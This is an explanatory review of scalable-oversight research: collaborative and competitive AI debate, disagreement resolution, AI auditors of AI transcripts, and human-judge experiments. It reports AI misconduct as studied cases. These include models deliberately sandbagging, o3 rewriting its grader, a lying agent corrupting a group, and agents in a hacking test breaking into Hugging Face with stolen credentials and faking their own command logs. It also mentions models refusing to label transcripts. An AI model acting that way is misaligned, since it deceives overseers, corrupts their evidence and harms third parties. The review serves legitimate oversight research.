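In *Towards Scalable Oversight with Collaborative Multi-Agent Debate in Error Detection*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) had pairs of language models debate whether another model's response contained an error. A language model, usually the same one as the first debater, judged the debate. The responses came from the RealMistake benchmark, where models had to write maths problems that met certain requirements, check claims against evidence, or decide whether a question was answerable.

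The debaters misread the requirements in their own favour, made overconfident claims, and steered the argument towards side issues. In a dispute over a maths problem, for example, one debater wrongly told the judge that "including the cost of the scooter is unnecessary". In most cases, competitive debate raised precision but sharply reduced recall compared with a single model, so the judge missed many more errors.

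### Debate with a shared goal

Their alternative, ColMAD (collaborative multi-agent debate), works as follows:

1. Each model decides separately whether the response contains an error.
2. If they agree, their verdict stands and there is no debate.
3. If they disagree, each defends its own verdict, but its instructions are to seek the truth. It names two to four checks that would settle the question, applies them to both sides, and looks for points the other model missed.
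4. Each model also acknowledges the other's strongest correct point, names a possible flaw in its own argument, and states its confidence. A program checks its quotations.
5. After two rounds, the judge reads the exchange and decides.

The shared goal exists only in the instructions, since the researchers did not train the models to cooperate. They scored the judge by F1, explained earlier, and by F2, which gives more weight to catching errors:

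F2 = 5 × precision × recall ÷ (4 × precision + recall)

The table shows average scores on GPT-4's responses, with GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B as the debaters. The row for flagging everything is calculated from the benchmark's error rates.

| Method | F1 | F2 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 74.9 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3.1 alone | 74.8 | 81.7 |
| Competitive debate, GPT-4o mini judging | 61.1 | 57.3 |
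| Competitive debate, Llama 3.1 judging | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Collaborative debate, GPT-4o mini judging | 76.3 | 86.3 |
| Collaborative debate, Llama 3.1 judging | 76.2 | 86.3 |
| Flagging every response as faulty | 76.8 | 89.2 |
| People | 92.0 | 89.4 |

Collaborative debate clearly beat competitive debate, but its advantage over a single model is harder to interpret. About 62% of GPT-4's responses contained an error, so a rater who flagged every response without reading any would have scored higher than collaborative debate on both measures. The F2 gain may therefore mean only that the judge flagged more responses. QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason at length, provide better evidence. Together they reached an F1 of 80.0, which is higher than they scored alone (73.3 and 75.4) and higher than flagging every response would score.

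The two models also have to differ. With two copies of GPT-4o mini, collaborative debate had an average F2 of 80.9, slightly worse than one copy alone. Chen and colleagues found that models from different companies were less likely to make the same mistakes. But even two different models will sometimes make the same mistake, and because of step 2, the judge never examines it.

### The argument from information theory

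The same paper offers a mathematical argument for cooperation. Let *Y* be the right verdict, *X*₀ the two models' first answers with their reasoning, and *M* the messages they exchange. R(*X*₀) is the lowest error rate a judge could achieve from the first answers alone. The paper's claims are:

error with competitive debate = R(*X*₀)

error with collaborative debate ≤ R(*X*₀)

Competitive debate therefore does not help an ideal judge, while collaborative debate may. The proof assumes that the judge weighs all evidence perfectly and that there is a limit to how far any message can sway the judge. It also assumes that cooperating debaters want to add information about the right verdict, *Y*. Each debater's reward is I(*Y*; *m* | *X*₀, earlier messages), which is how much its message *m* reduces uncertainty about *Y*, given what the judge already has.

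For competing debaters, the proof assumes that both sides argue so well that the judge can't learn from their messages which side is right. The paper compares this to "cheap talk" in economics, where messages take no effort to send and the receiver has no reason to believe them. But the case for debate depends on the judge being able to check evidence that a liar cannot fake, such as a pixel or a quotation. If such evidence exists, the messages do carry information, and the first result no longer follows.

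The comparison also favours cooperation by definition, since it takes the worst equilibrium for competing debaters and the best one for cooperating debaters. Cooperation does not always strictly lower the error rate when the messages carry information, although the paper claims it does. Suppose a judge is 90% sure of a verdict, and the messages are equally likely to move this to 85% or 95%. They carry information, but the judge gives the same verdict either way and is still wrong 10% of the time.

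The argument does show that agents can help if their goal is for the judge to learn the truth, which few people would dispute. It doesn't show how to produce such agents. Chen and colleagues suggest training them on the information reward, but a developer would need to know the right verdicts to calculate that reward.

They also distinguish their scheme from discussions in which the agents try to reach a consensus. A judge who sees only what the agents agree on misses any information in the disagreements. When they tested one such method, its average F2 was about 76, lower than that of either model alone.

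### Finding the crux

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, do aim for consensus. They borrow from human mediation, and in particular from Double Crux, a technique in which two people look for the point on which their disagreement turns. This crux may be a premise, a step in the reasoning or a smaller question. Their scheme uses two strong models as advisers:

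1. Each adviser answers the question separately and explains its reasoning in a few steps.
2. Each reads the other's reasoning and lists every concrete conflict between them, such as a different number or an unstated assumption. For each conflict, it says which side has the stronger argument.
3. Each keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning, and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
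4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they agree, up to five times.
5. The judge checks whether the agreed reasoning is sound and may reject it. If the advisers still disagree, the judge decides which has the stronger case.

One test question asked which of several numbers is the right intermediate result when making 24 from 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once. Claude Sonnet 4 chose 3/7, because (3 + 3/7) × 7 = 24. GPT-4o chose 6, from 3 + 3, but its calculation to reach 24 was 3 × 7 + 3, which leaves out a 7. The right answer depends on whether any complete solution uses 6 as an intermediate result. In a standard debate, GPT-4o had to defend 6 for all five rounds and never produced such a solution. Disagreement Resolution lets an adviser in this position concede.

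The judge is instructed to rely on logic and consistency rather than knowledge of the subject. In the puzzle, that is enough to see that GPT-4o's route uses only three numbers. But on a question about gene therapy, a consistent argument can still rest on a premise that the judge doesn't realise is false.

### Results on expert questions

Jiang and colleagues tested the scheme on multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level biology, physics and chemistry), SuperGPQA (285 graduate disciplines) and Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE (very hard questions in over 100 subjects). The judges saw everything the advisers saw, so the experiment tested a gap in capability rather than in information.

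The two advisers were either GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, or GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The main judges were two weaker models, GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3 4B, and no people took part. The researchers kept 620 cases in which the advisers disagreed and exactly one was right, so choosing between their answers at random would give 50% accuracy.

The table shows accuracy averaged over the four combinations of advisers and judge. With "separate advice", the judge read arguments from both advisers, but neither adviser saw the other's arguments.

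| Test | Judge alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement Resolution | Stronger adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 24% | 56% | 57% | 71% | 63% |
| SuperGPQA | 17% | 59% | 52% | 66% | 69% |
| HLE | 17% | 55% | 38% | 49% | 62% |
| All three | 20% | 57% | 49% | 62% | 65% |

Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 13 points on average, but debate did no better here than a random choice between the two answers. Always accepting the stronger adviser's first answer would have been more accurate overall than either scheme. On HLE, separate advice also beat both schemes.

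A developer may not know which adviser is stronger, so the researchers repeated the test on a sample where each was right about half the time. Disagreement Resolution averaged 59%, compared with 42% for debate. The discussion therefore helped the advisers find the right answer, although the average on HLE was only 43%.

The advantage over debate was also much larger for GLM and Kimi, at 21 points, than for GPT-4o and Claude, at 4 points. One reason may be that GPT-4o conceded almost regardless of who was right. It gave up a right answer in about 86% of the moves where it held one, and a wrong answer in about 87%. Kimi gave up right answers 27% of the time and wrong ones 48%, so the judge could learn more from its concessions about which answer was right.

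Models often change their answers without being persuaded. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), 37% of answers on a test of professional knowledge changed when models reconsidered them without seeing anyone else's. So when one adviser concedes, that is weak evidence that the other made a good argument.

### What the judge contributed

The advisers ended up agreeing in 607 cases. GPT-4o mini, as judge, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them, even though more than a third of these answers were wrong. The final accuracy was therefore essentially that of the advisers. The researchers describe this as an advantage, because the scheme then depends little on the judge's ability. But it also means that an assisted rating reached this way essentially reflects the advisers' judgment.

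They also prove that cooperation beats debate for a sufficiently weak judge if the advisers are well calibrated. If *β* is the average squared difference between an adviser's confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, then:

probability that both advisers end on the right answer ≥ 1 − 8*β*

This bound is not very informative for the experiment. The researchers converted low, medium and high confidence to 25%, 50% and 75%, so *β* could not fall below 0.0625, and the bound could never guarantee more than 50%. When the advisers moved to a wrong answer or stayed with one, *β* was between 0.41 and 0.55, too high for the bound to guarantee anything.

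The advantage of cooperation disappeared with stronger judges. For the GPT-4o and Claude pair, Disagreement Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but did about 3 points worse than debate with the stronger ones. Human judges might also benefit more from debate than the model judges did, as people did in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*.

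### If one agent is trying to mislead

Irving and colleagues designed debate for agents that might lie. The two cooperative schemes rely on agents following an instruction to seek the truth, and neither study included an agent secretly trying to deceive the judge. Chen and colleagues do write about dishonest debaters, but they mean models that argue badly for a wrong answer. They say cooperation helps when limited ability keeps models from being perfectly honest, and they acknowledge that their own debaters still made overconfident claims. For future work, they propose training models to be honest.

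Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers mostly follow instructions and reason reliably. They argue that a fundamentally dishonest model would make debate and Disagreement Resolution "similarly vulnerable". This is plausible if both advisers are dishonest, because neither will expose the lie. If only one is dishonest, the honest adviser in a debate keeps objecting until the end, but in Disagreement Resolution it may give in, leaving the judge with two advisers who agree.

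They came closest to testing this when they told one adviser to put winning the other's agreement ahead of finding the truth. On GPQA, the judge's accuracy stayed between 67% and 68%. But they did not tell the adviser to defend an answer it knew to be wrong, so the result provides little evidence about deliberate deception.

Other research suggests that a liar can do great damage in a cooperating group. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five copies of a model different parts of a story about an object that people kept moving. The agents could work out where it ended up by combining what they had seen. One agent was a key witness. When all five were honest, most of the other four found the right place in 72.5% of runs. When the witness lied, this fell to 14.2%. The honest agents repeated the false testimony, and it continued to spread after the liar had left.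 Grok 4.5 did best of the models in honest groups but worst in groups with a liar. There was no judge, and the liar had seen evidence that some of the others had not, so a lie might be easier to expose when every agent can read the same material.

Telling agents to care about the truth may not prevent even honest mistakes. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), researchers told cooperating models that they would be paid only for correct answers. This did not significantly reduce how often the models switched from a right answer to a wrong one, and in many cases they switched more often.

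A developer could combine the two approaches by letting agents cooperate first and then assigning another agent to attack whatever they agree on. The attacker would give the judge a reason to examine the consensus, but neither study tested this combination.

### Deciding when to trust an agreement

Agents can agree on a wrong answer even when none of them is lying. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026) found that groups of three agents usually settled on the answer that two of them had favoured at the start, including when it was wrong. In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), three different models discussed exam questions and unanimously agreed on a wrong answer for 23.9% of the questions on which they had first disagreed.

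Wang and colleagues use the agents' stated probabilities to decide when a person should step in. They average the probabilities for each possible answer, then use questions with known answers to set a cut-off that the right answer will clear at least 95% of the time. On a new question, the system acts on its own only if exactly one answer clears the cut-off. Otherwise it refers the question to a person.

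This referred 81.9% of the 586 unanimous wrong answers to a person, leaving about 106 that the system would have acted on. Simpler rules, such as referring every question where the highest average probability is too low, caught a similar share but lacked the 95% guarantee. The guarantee holds only if new questions resemble the ones used to set the cut-off and the agents behave the same way on both. It would fail if an agent answered honestly while the developer set the cut-off and lied afterwards.

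## AI agents that test a system and report evidence to human raters

Critics and debaters usually start from an answer that the judge already has. But to rate whether a chatbot gives careless health advice, or whether a coding agent cheats when a task is too hard, someone must first make the system act in many situations or search the records of what it has done. Either job can be far too large for people, so investigators give it to AI agents. The human rating then depends on evidence that the agents produced or selected.

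### From a probe to a rating

An investigation of this kind has five steps:

1. The investigators choose probes, meaning situations, tasks or questions that might reveal how the system behaves.
2. Agents run the probes and record what the system does.
3. Agents select the excerpts that seem to matter.
4. Agents write a report explaining the excerpts.
5. A person reads the report and rates the system.

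After an accident, when the system has already acted, collecting the records replaces the first two steps.

Raters won't see a fault if none of the agent's probes trigger it. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed under certain conditions. A second team could not reliably tell the underperforming models from the harmless ones. Tests that looked only at the models' outputs failed because the underperforming models convincingly imitated a weaker model.

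A probe can also change the behaviour it is meant to reveal if the system can tell a test from real use. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) supplied Petri, an automated auditing agent, with instructions, tools and code from real deployments. Its score on a measure of how closely audits resemble real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The models under audit cheated about as often as before, so the less realistic audits had probably not hidden much cheating in this case.

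In the next two steps, an agent may overlook the one revealing passage in a long record or describe it misleadingly. The rater can't easily notice either mistake without reading the record. Finally, the rater may misjudge good evidence or have no time to read it.

Faults can be missed at each stage between testing and rating, and the losses compound. Suppose the probes trigger 60% of a system's serious faults, the agents include 80% of those in their report and describe 90% of the included faults correctly, and the rater recognises 90% of the correctly described ones. Only 39% of the serious faults then affect the rating. A perfect rater would raise this to just 43%, because the report omits or misdescribes the rest.

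Evidence of blatant misconduct may make it through all five steps to the human rater. In a trial at Anthropic, a person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models that were overtly committing sabotage and did not flag either of the two benign models. Five models are too few to estimate an error rate, and covert sabotage would be harder to find.

### A panel of agents that interview a chatbot

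In *Logarithmic Scores, Power-Law Discoveries*, Jung and Na (2026) tested a panel of 32 AI agents that question a chatbot and rate it. Each agent had a persona with its own occupation, age, expertise and personality. Each discussed 15 tasks with the chatbot, in areas such as healthcare and software support, and kept a private diary where it recorded scores from 0 to 1 and any problems. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the chatbot was GPT-5.4. A repeat with GLM-5 questioning DeepSeek V3.2 brought the total to 960 conversations.

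The personas affected what the agents noticed. In one example, the chatbot answered a report of an account error with general advice such as restarting the browser. The agent playing a chief technology officer scored the answer 0.4 because it ignored the error code the agent had mentioned. The agent playing a student scored it 0.8 and wanted to know why the problem happens.

For comparison, Jung and Na recruited 50 people online to talk to GPT-5.4 and rate it on the same scale. After removing incomplete and duplicate submissions, they had 86 conversations with 43 people. On average, two people who rated the same task differed by 0.201, and a person and an agent differed by 0.188.

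An ordinary significance test found no difference between these two figures, but that alone does not show that they are equivalent. So the researchers also tested whether the data ruled out a gap of more than 0.05 in either direction. The 90% confidence interval for the gap ran from −0.038 to 0.012, which rules out a gap that large. On this test, an agent's score differs from a person's about as much as another person's would.

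That standard is easy to meet when people disagree so much. A program that ignored the conversations and gave each one 0.77, the average human score, would probably have differed from people by only about 0.15. The agents and the people also disagreed about which tasks the chatbot handled well. On a simple question about business software, people gave an average of 0.73 and the agents 0.59, while on a simple programming question people gave 0.60 and the agents 0.81. Across all 15 tasks, the correlation between the human and agent averages is only about 0.2. Each human average comes from between three and ten people, so chance may explain much of the mismatch, but the study provides little evidence that the panel would rank tasks as people do.

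The panel's scores were internally consistent. Jung and Na measured the panel's reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in a panel's average scores that reflects differences between tasks rather than the choice of agents. They also ran a control with 32 identical agents that had no personas.

| Agents on the panel | Reliability with personas | Reliability without personas |
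|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| 8 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Jung and Na describe the growth as logarithmic, but the figures match the standard formula for averaging scores whose errors are independent. If one agent has a reliability of 0.29, then:

reliability of *k* agents = 0.29*k* ÷ (1 + 0.29(*k* − 1))

For eight agents, this is 2.32 ÷ 3.03, or 0.77. As with a panel of human judges, averaging does not remove errors that all the agents share. Jung and Na acknowledge that if the underlying model is biased toward long answers, for example, every agent's score may shift in the same direction, and this shift will not show in the reliability figure.

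Larger panels also found more problems. After the researchers merged descriptions of the same problem, the number of distinct problems rose by about 60% each time the panel doubled in size. Eight agents reached 82% of the reliability of 32 but found only 42% of the problems that 32 found, so a panel large enough to produce a steady score can still miss most of what a larger one would find.

The researchers argue that agents help by probing different aspects of the chatbot. Differences in how harshly agents scored overall accounted for only 0.3% of the variation in scores, and differences between tasks accounted for 29%. The other 71% depended on the combination of agent and task. But each agent normally did each task only once, so the 71% mixes the effect of asking different questions with randomness.

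The expert personas provide better evidence. The eight experts reported problems in 114 categories and the seven novices in 60. When GLM-5 rescored every transcript without knowing the persona, it gave the expert-led conversations slightly lower marks on average (0.909 versus 0.934). The experts' lower scores therefore apparently reflected weaknesses that their questions had exposed, not just stricter marking. In one programming task, the expert described the faulty connection in such detail that the chatbot had to give a precise diagnosis, while the novice's vague complaint could be answered with general advice.

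Personas are not essential, however. The identical agents matched the panel's reliability, and the number of issues they found grew at nearly the same rate, because even copies of one agent have different conversations. But in a smaller test on three tasks, agents with detailed personas recorded 47% more observations per conversation than agents with simple ones.

The human participants also read three of the agents' diaries for the same task. Of the participants, 41% said the AI had found issues they had missed, and 19% said they had found issues the AI had missed. Nobody verified that the issues were real faults. Jung and Na recommend using a panel to find possible problems for people to review, not as a replacement for human testing.

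### Reading the records of a real incident

In July 2026, AI agents taking a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to establish what happened. During six days at OpenAI, they had access to about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had used to coordinate. Many transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that language models process).

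Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, did most of the reading for the researchers, who used about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The main method was twelve searches of all the transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving people, tampering with records or trying to alert a human. For every relevant passage, Sol explained what was happening and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated passages and a random sample of the rest, looked up their context, and wrote a report.

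Some of the mistakes were simple. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One attacking agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The analysis agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. The researchers then asked a second analysis agent, running the same model, to review the case. It made the account more misleading by suggesting that the first had overstated how worrying the behaviour was, since the other attacking agents had approved the change.

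The agents' findings depended heavily on the question they were given. An early sweep for deception missed that some attackers had faked command results in their own transcripts. The researchers discovered this in follow-up work and added a sweep for tampering, which led them to at least 96 successful cases. The fakes they found were small experiments and easy to recognise, but they show that a record can be false before analysis begins.

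The researchers also had too little time to read everything the analysis agents wrote. It came to well over a thousand pages, was often hard to understand, and did not highlight the most important findings. The researchers read little of the analysis from the sweeps on joint projects and team structures.

METR also could not rule out that Sol had lied to it. About 5% of the agents in the attack were running on Sol, so the model was helping to investigate its own conduct. METR noticed no specific lies but is not confident that it would have detected them.

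The researchers spot-checked the analysis by hand, but short passages often made no sense without a lot of context. They had better ways to check the answers to two narrower questions.

The first was whether they had the right transcripts. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The researchers drew 100 messages at random and had an analysis agent look for each writer's transcript. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the agent found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six, so the agent had missed some, but most of the writers' transcripts were still absent. After OpenAI supplied a much larger set, an agent traced 93 of 100 newly sampled messages to the exact action that produced them, and six more to a likely writer.

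The second was when each action took place, which the transcripts did not record. The analysis agents estimated the times from moments when an attacker had happened to see a clock. To test the estimates, the researchers hid about 139,000 of these known times, one at a time, and compared each with its estimate. Half the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was about nine hours off. The estimates were also within a few minutes of 20 true times that OpenAI supplied. The researchers had no similar way to check what an attacker had intended.

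METR thinks a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors the analysis agents made. It also says a similar investigation without AI would have been completely infeasible in the time available.

### How much misconduct AI auditors catch

Nobody knows how many of Sol's judgements were wrong, because nobody labelled the transcripts. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) measured auditors' errors on an earlier collection of transcripts in which METR's human reviewers had labelled misconduct. The auditors were GPT-5, GPT-5 nano, GPT-6 Astra, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

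The strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to raise its score, and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which it hides its abilities, while wrongly flagging 5% of the transcripts that had neither problem. In one easy case, OpenAI's o3 rewrote the function that graded its work so that the work would always pass. Its reasoning described the change, and every auditor agreed with the human label.

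Real sandbagging may be harder to catch. Most of the examples came from telling a model to sabotage its task and then editing that instruction out of its reasoning. A model that sandbags without being told to might leave different traces.

Two newer models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label any of the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have worked, but they kept METR's original wording as far as possible to keep the results comparable. An investigator who switches to a more capable auditor may therefore have to rewrite the prompt and measure the auditor's error rates again.

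When misconduct is rare, most flags are false alarms. If 100 out of 10,000 transcripts contain sandbagging, an auditor that catches 80% of it at a 5% false alarm rate correctly flags 80 transcripts and wrongly flags 495. A stricter auditor would raise fewer false alarms but miss more cases. Hall and Thompson conclude that the models they tested are unsuitable when an investigator has to catch nearly every case.

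They consider the same auditors extremely useful for estimating how common misconduct is. If the auditor's error rates are known, the calculation is:

share with misconduct = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

In the example, the auditor flags 5.75% of the transcripts, and (5.75 − 5) ÷ (80 − 5) gives the correct answer of 1%. But when misconduct is this rare, a small change in the auditor's error rate can make the estimate badly wrong. If the auditor wrongly flagged 4% of the sound transcripts instead of 5%, it would flag 4.76% of all transcripts, and an investigator who still assumed 5% would estimate a negative rate of misconduct. People would need to check a sample of the new transcripts to find out whether the old error rates still apply.

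### Dividing the search for sabotaged research

AI developers increasingly use AI systems for safety research, and a misaligned system could subtly sabotage that work. Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of detecting such sabotage in the research note *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*. They used Auditing Sabotage Bench, a test based on nine AI safety research projects, in which an auditor has to tell real code from subtly sabotaged versions. People do poorly on this test. The judges in the experiments were language models.

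Debate gave little or no benefit over a single model judging alone. The researchers then divided the search among many parallel agents, each investigating a different, well-defined way someone might have sabotaged the project. This method's AUROC was about 0.09 higher than the single judge's, but the difference was within noise.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a judge's suspicion scores separate sabotaged projects from sound ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen sabotaged project gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose three sabotaged projects score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three sound ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The sabotaged project scores higher in seven of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7 ÷ 9, or about 0.78.

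A gain of 0.09 would put about nine more pairs in every hundred in the right order. That would be useful if it were real, but a larger test may find a smaller gain or none. AUROC also summarises performance over every possible cut-off for raising an alarm, so unlike Hall and Thompson's figures, it does not show how much sabotage a judge would catch at a false alarm rate of 5%.

The difference may arise because a debate helps a judge weigh a fault only after a debater has found it. In a large codebase, finding the fault may be the harder part, as it was in the long physics arguments where honest debaters failed. Giving each agent a narrow question makes the agents less likely to all search the same places, but someone still has to think of the right questions. METR's first sweep for deception missed the faked commands for much the same reason.

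## Whether debate makes judgements more accurate

Debate did little to help the model judges that searched research code for sabotage. Researchers have tested it far more often on questions with known answers, where they can count the correct verdicts. Compared with direct judgement, the effect of debate on accuracy in these studies ranges from a gain of 28 percentage points to a loss of 25.

### Early experiments with human judges

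Two experiments in 2022 found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 writers to read stories from a draft of the QuALITY reading test and argue for one of two answers. Each argument was at most 500 characters long and came with one to three short passages from the story. The 194 judges, recruited online, had 90 seconds to look at the story before choosing an answer. Some saw only the story, some also saw the writers' passages, and some saw the story, passages and arguments. Judges were least accurate with the story alone and most accurate with the passages but no arguments.

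The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. In a follow-up survey, a quarter of the judges said they mistrusted the arguments. The researchers thought rebuttals might help. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, but people still did about equally well with and without the arguments.

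Michael and colleagues hid the stories from the judges, who saw only the quotations that the debaters chose to reveal. Nineteen people, most of them undergraduates on New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges. Because the stories were fiction, the judges had almost no basis for choosing an answer at first, and in 91% of debates they began by giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. They chose the right answer in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, and the debates were about a third shorter.

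The researchers introduced consultancy in June 2023, four months after they began collecting debates. Everyone had more practice by then, so the comparison was not fully controlled. Debate also had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 did the arguing. Michael and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 was not yet skilled enough at arguing or deceiving, or that they had not worked hard enough on its instructions. In 46% of the human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, a mistake that better debaters should make less often.

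Khan and colleagues got better results from AI debaters a few months later. They used the same kind of question and hid the story again, but GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 drafts of each speech and a second model picked the most persuasive. After training and screening, 21 people judged the debates and gave 953 verdicts in the final test.

| Judge | Alone | With a consultant | With a debate | With the whole story |
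|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| Models | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |

With human judges, debate recovered 97% of the gap if the ceiling is set at 89%, and 70% if it is set at 100%. With model judges, debate recovered about 63% of the gap and consultancy about 13%.

The human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When the researchers discarded debate verdicts given with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and 94% of the verdicts on those questions were right.

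Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the AI speakers were, with models as judges. More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Persuasive skill therefore seems to help judges only when someone equally skilled argues back, as the theory of debate predicts. This was a fairly easy test for debate, however, because the debaters' earlier training had encouraged them to be honest.

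Both studies relied on verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues limit their findings to debates with evidence of this kind.

### Debates in which nothing is hidden

Kenton and colleagues tested whether these gains extend beyond questions about hidden texts. They used nine sets of questions and no human participants. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges were four models ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself.

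Three of the sets included a text that the judges could not see. On these, every judge except Gemma 7B, the weakest, was more accurate with debate than with direct judgement. But all four judges were most accurate when they were instead given the text to read, so debate only partly made up for not seeing it.

Five other sets hid nothing. They covered general knowledge, common misconceptions, school mathematics, formal logic and graduate-level science. Here the value of debate depended on the judge:

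| Model judge | Debate compared with direct judgement |
|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | Less accurate |
| GPT-3.5 | More accurate |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (same model as the debaters) | Less accurate |

Nor did debate significantly help on the ninth set, which combined images with text. Debate beat consultancy throughout, but the researchers consider that a low bar because they had assigned the consultant its side.

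They then read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. Twelve were about formal logic, and in 11 of those the judge had made its own logical error. Often the losing debater had correctly pointed out the flaw, but the judge did not act on it. Some judges evidently could not use a good argument or did not check it. Elasky and colleagues later identified, as one of their conditions for critics, that the judge can use a good argument and does check it. The other 12 debates concerned common misconceptions. In six of them, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater chose a reading that suited its answer.

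Kenton and colleagues suggest the results may also be weak because judging debates is unfamiliar to models, which developers train mostly to answer questions directly. If so, some training in judging could help, but the researchers did not test this.

### People who already have an opinion

Judges start with no reason to favour either answer about a QuALITY story, but real raters often already have opinions about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) studied 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. Both groups judged claims that experts had already checked against scientific papers, for example that homemade cloth masks block the virus less well than surgical ones.

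Each person said whether a claim was true, then spent about 11 minutes with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. The debaters and consultants could cite reference sources. There were 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges' views | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
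| Everyone | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

The paper's abstract reports that debate helped people with mainstream beliefs by 15.2 points and sceptics by 4.7. These figures compare final accuracy after debate with final accuracy after consultancy. Both groups gained about seven points from debate relative to their starting accuracy. The groups differed in how they responded to a consultant, who made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics slightly more accurate. That difference could also be due to chance, since a test of whether the benefit of debate depended on people's beliefs was not statistically significant.

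Consultants did the most damage when they argued against a judge who was right. Only 39.5% of mainstream judges who began with the right answer kept it after a consultant argued for the wrong one, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Having an opposing debater prevented much of this damage. Across all sessions, mainstream judges switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

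The sceptics' starting accuracy was only about two percentage points below the mainstream group's in the debates and about four points below it in the consultancies. Their general views on the pandemic were evidently a poor predictor of what they would believe about a specific claim, so the comparison between the groups is weaker evidence about strongly biased judges than it might seem. Confidence in the specific claim is a more direct measure of bias. Debate corrected judges 61.5% of the time when they began with a wrong answer and little confidence in it, and 33.3% of the time when they were more than 70% confident in it.

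The researchers also ran debates about climate claims, but only model judges rated them. The human results therefore cover only COVID-19, and most people had already heard many arguments about it.

### Unfamiliar science

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports a larger experiment on subjects that few people know well. Maria Victoria Carro led the study, as she did her group's earlier one on debaters' beliefs. The researchers chose ten topics in science and technology, including mirror life, nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each.

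One pair of statements concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so held back an existing market. The false one was that the government paid for exploratory research and then gave up because the idea was not viable. Someone who thinks nobody ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably find the false statement more plausible. The researchers first asked people about general beliefs like this one, and made sure that roughly half of those in each condition held the correct belief.

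Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated, each defending one of the two statements, in three rounds of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden text to quote from, and nothing in the procedure checked their evidence. Each debater also had to stay consistent with the general belief behind its statement, even if the model's own knowledge contradicted that belief. In the supersonic debate, one side cited Concorde, and the other replied that a government cannot ban something that does not functionally exist.

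The study included 507 people across five conditions, and each person saw one debate or consultancy. In three conditions people judged alone, and in the other two they went on to discuss the debate in groups. Everyone chose a statement and rated their confidence both before and after.

| Condition | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |
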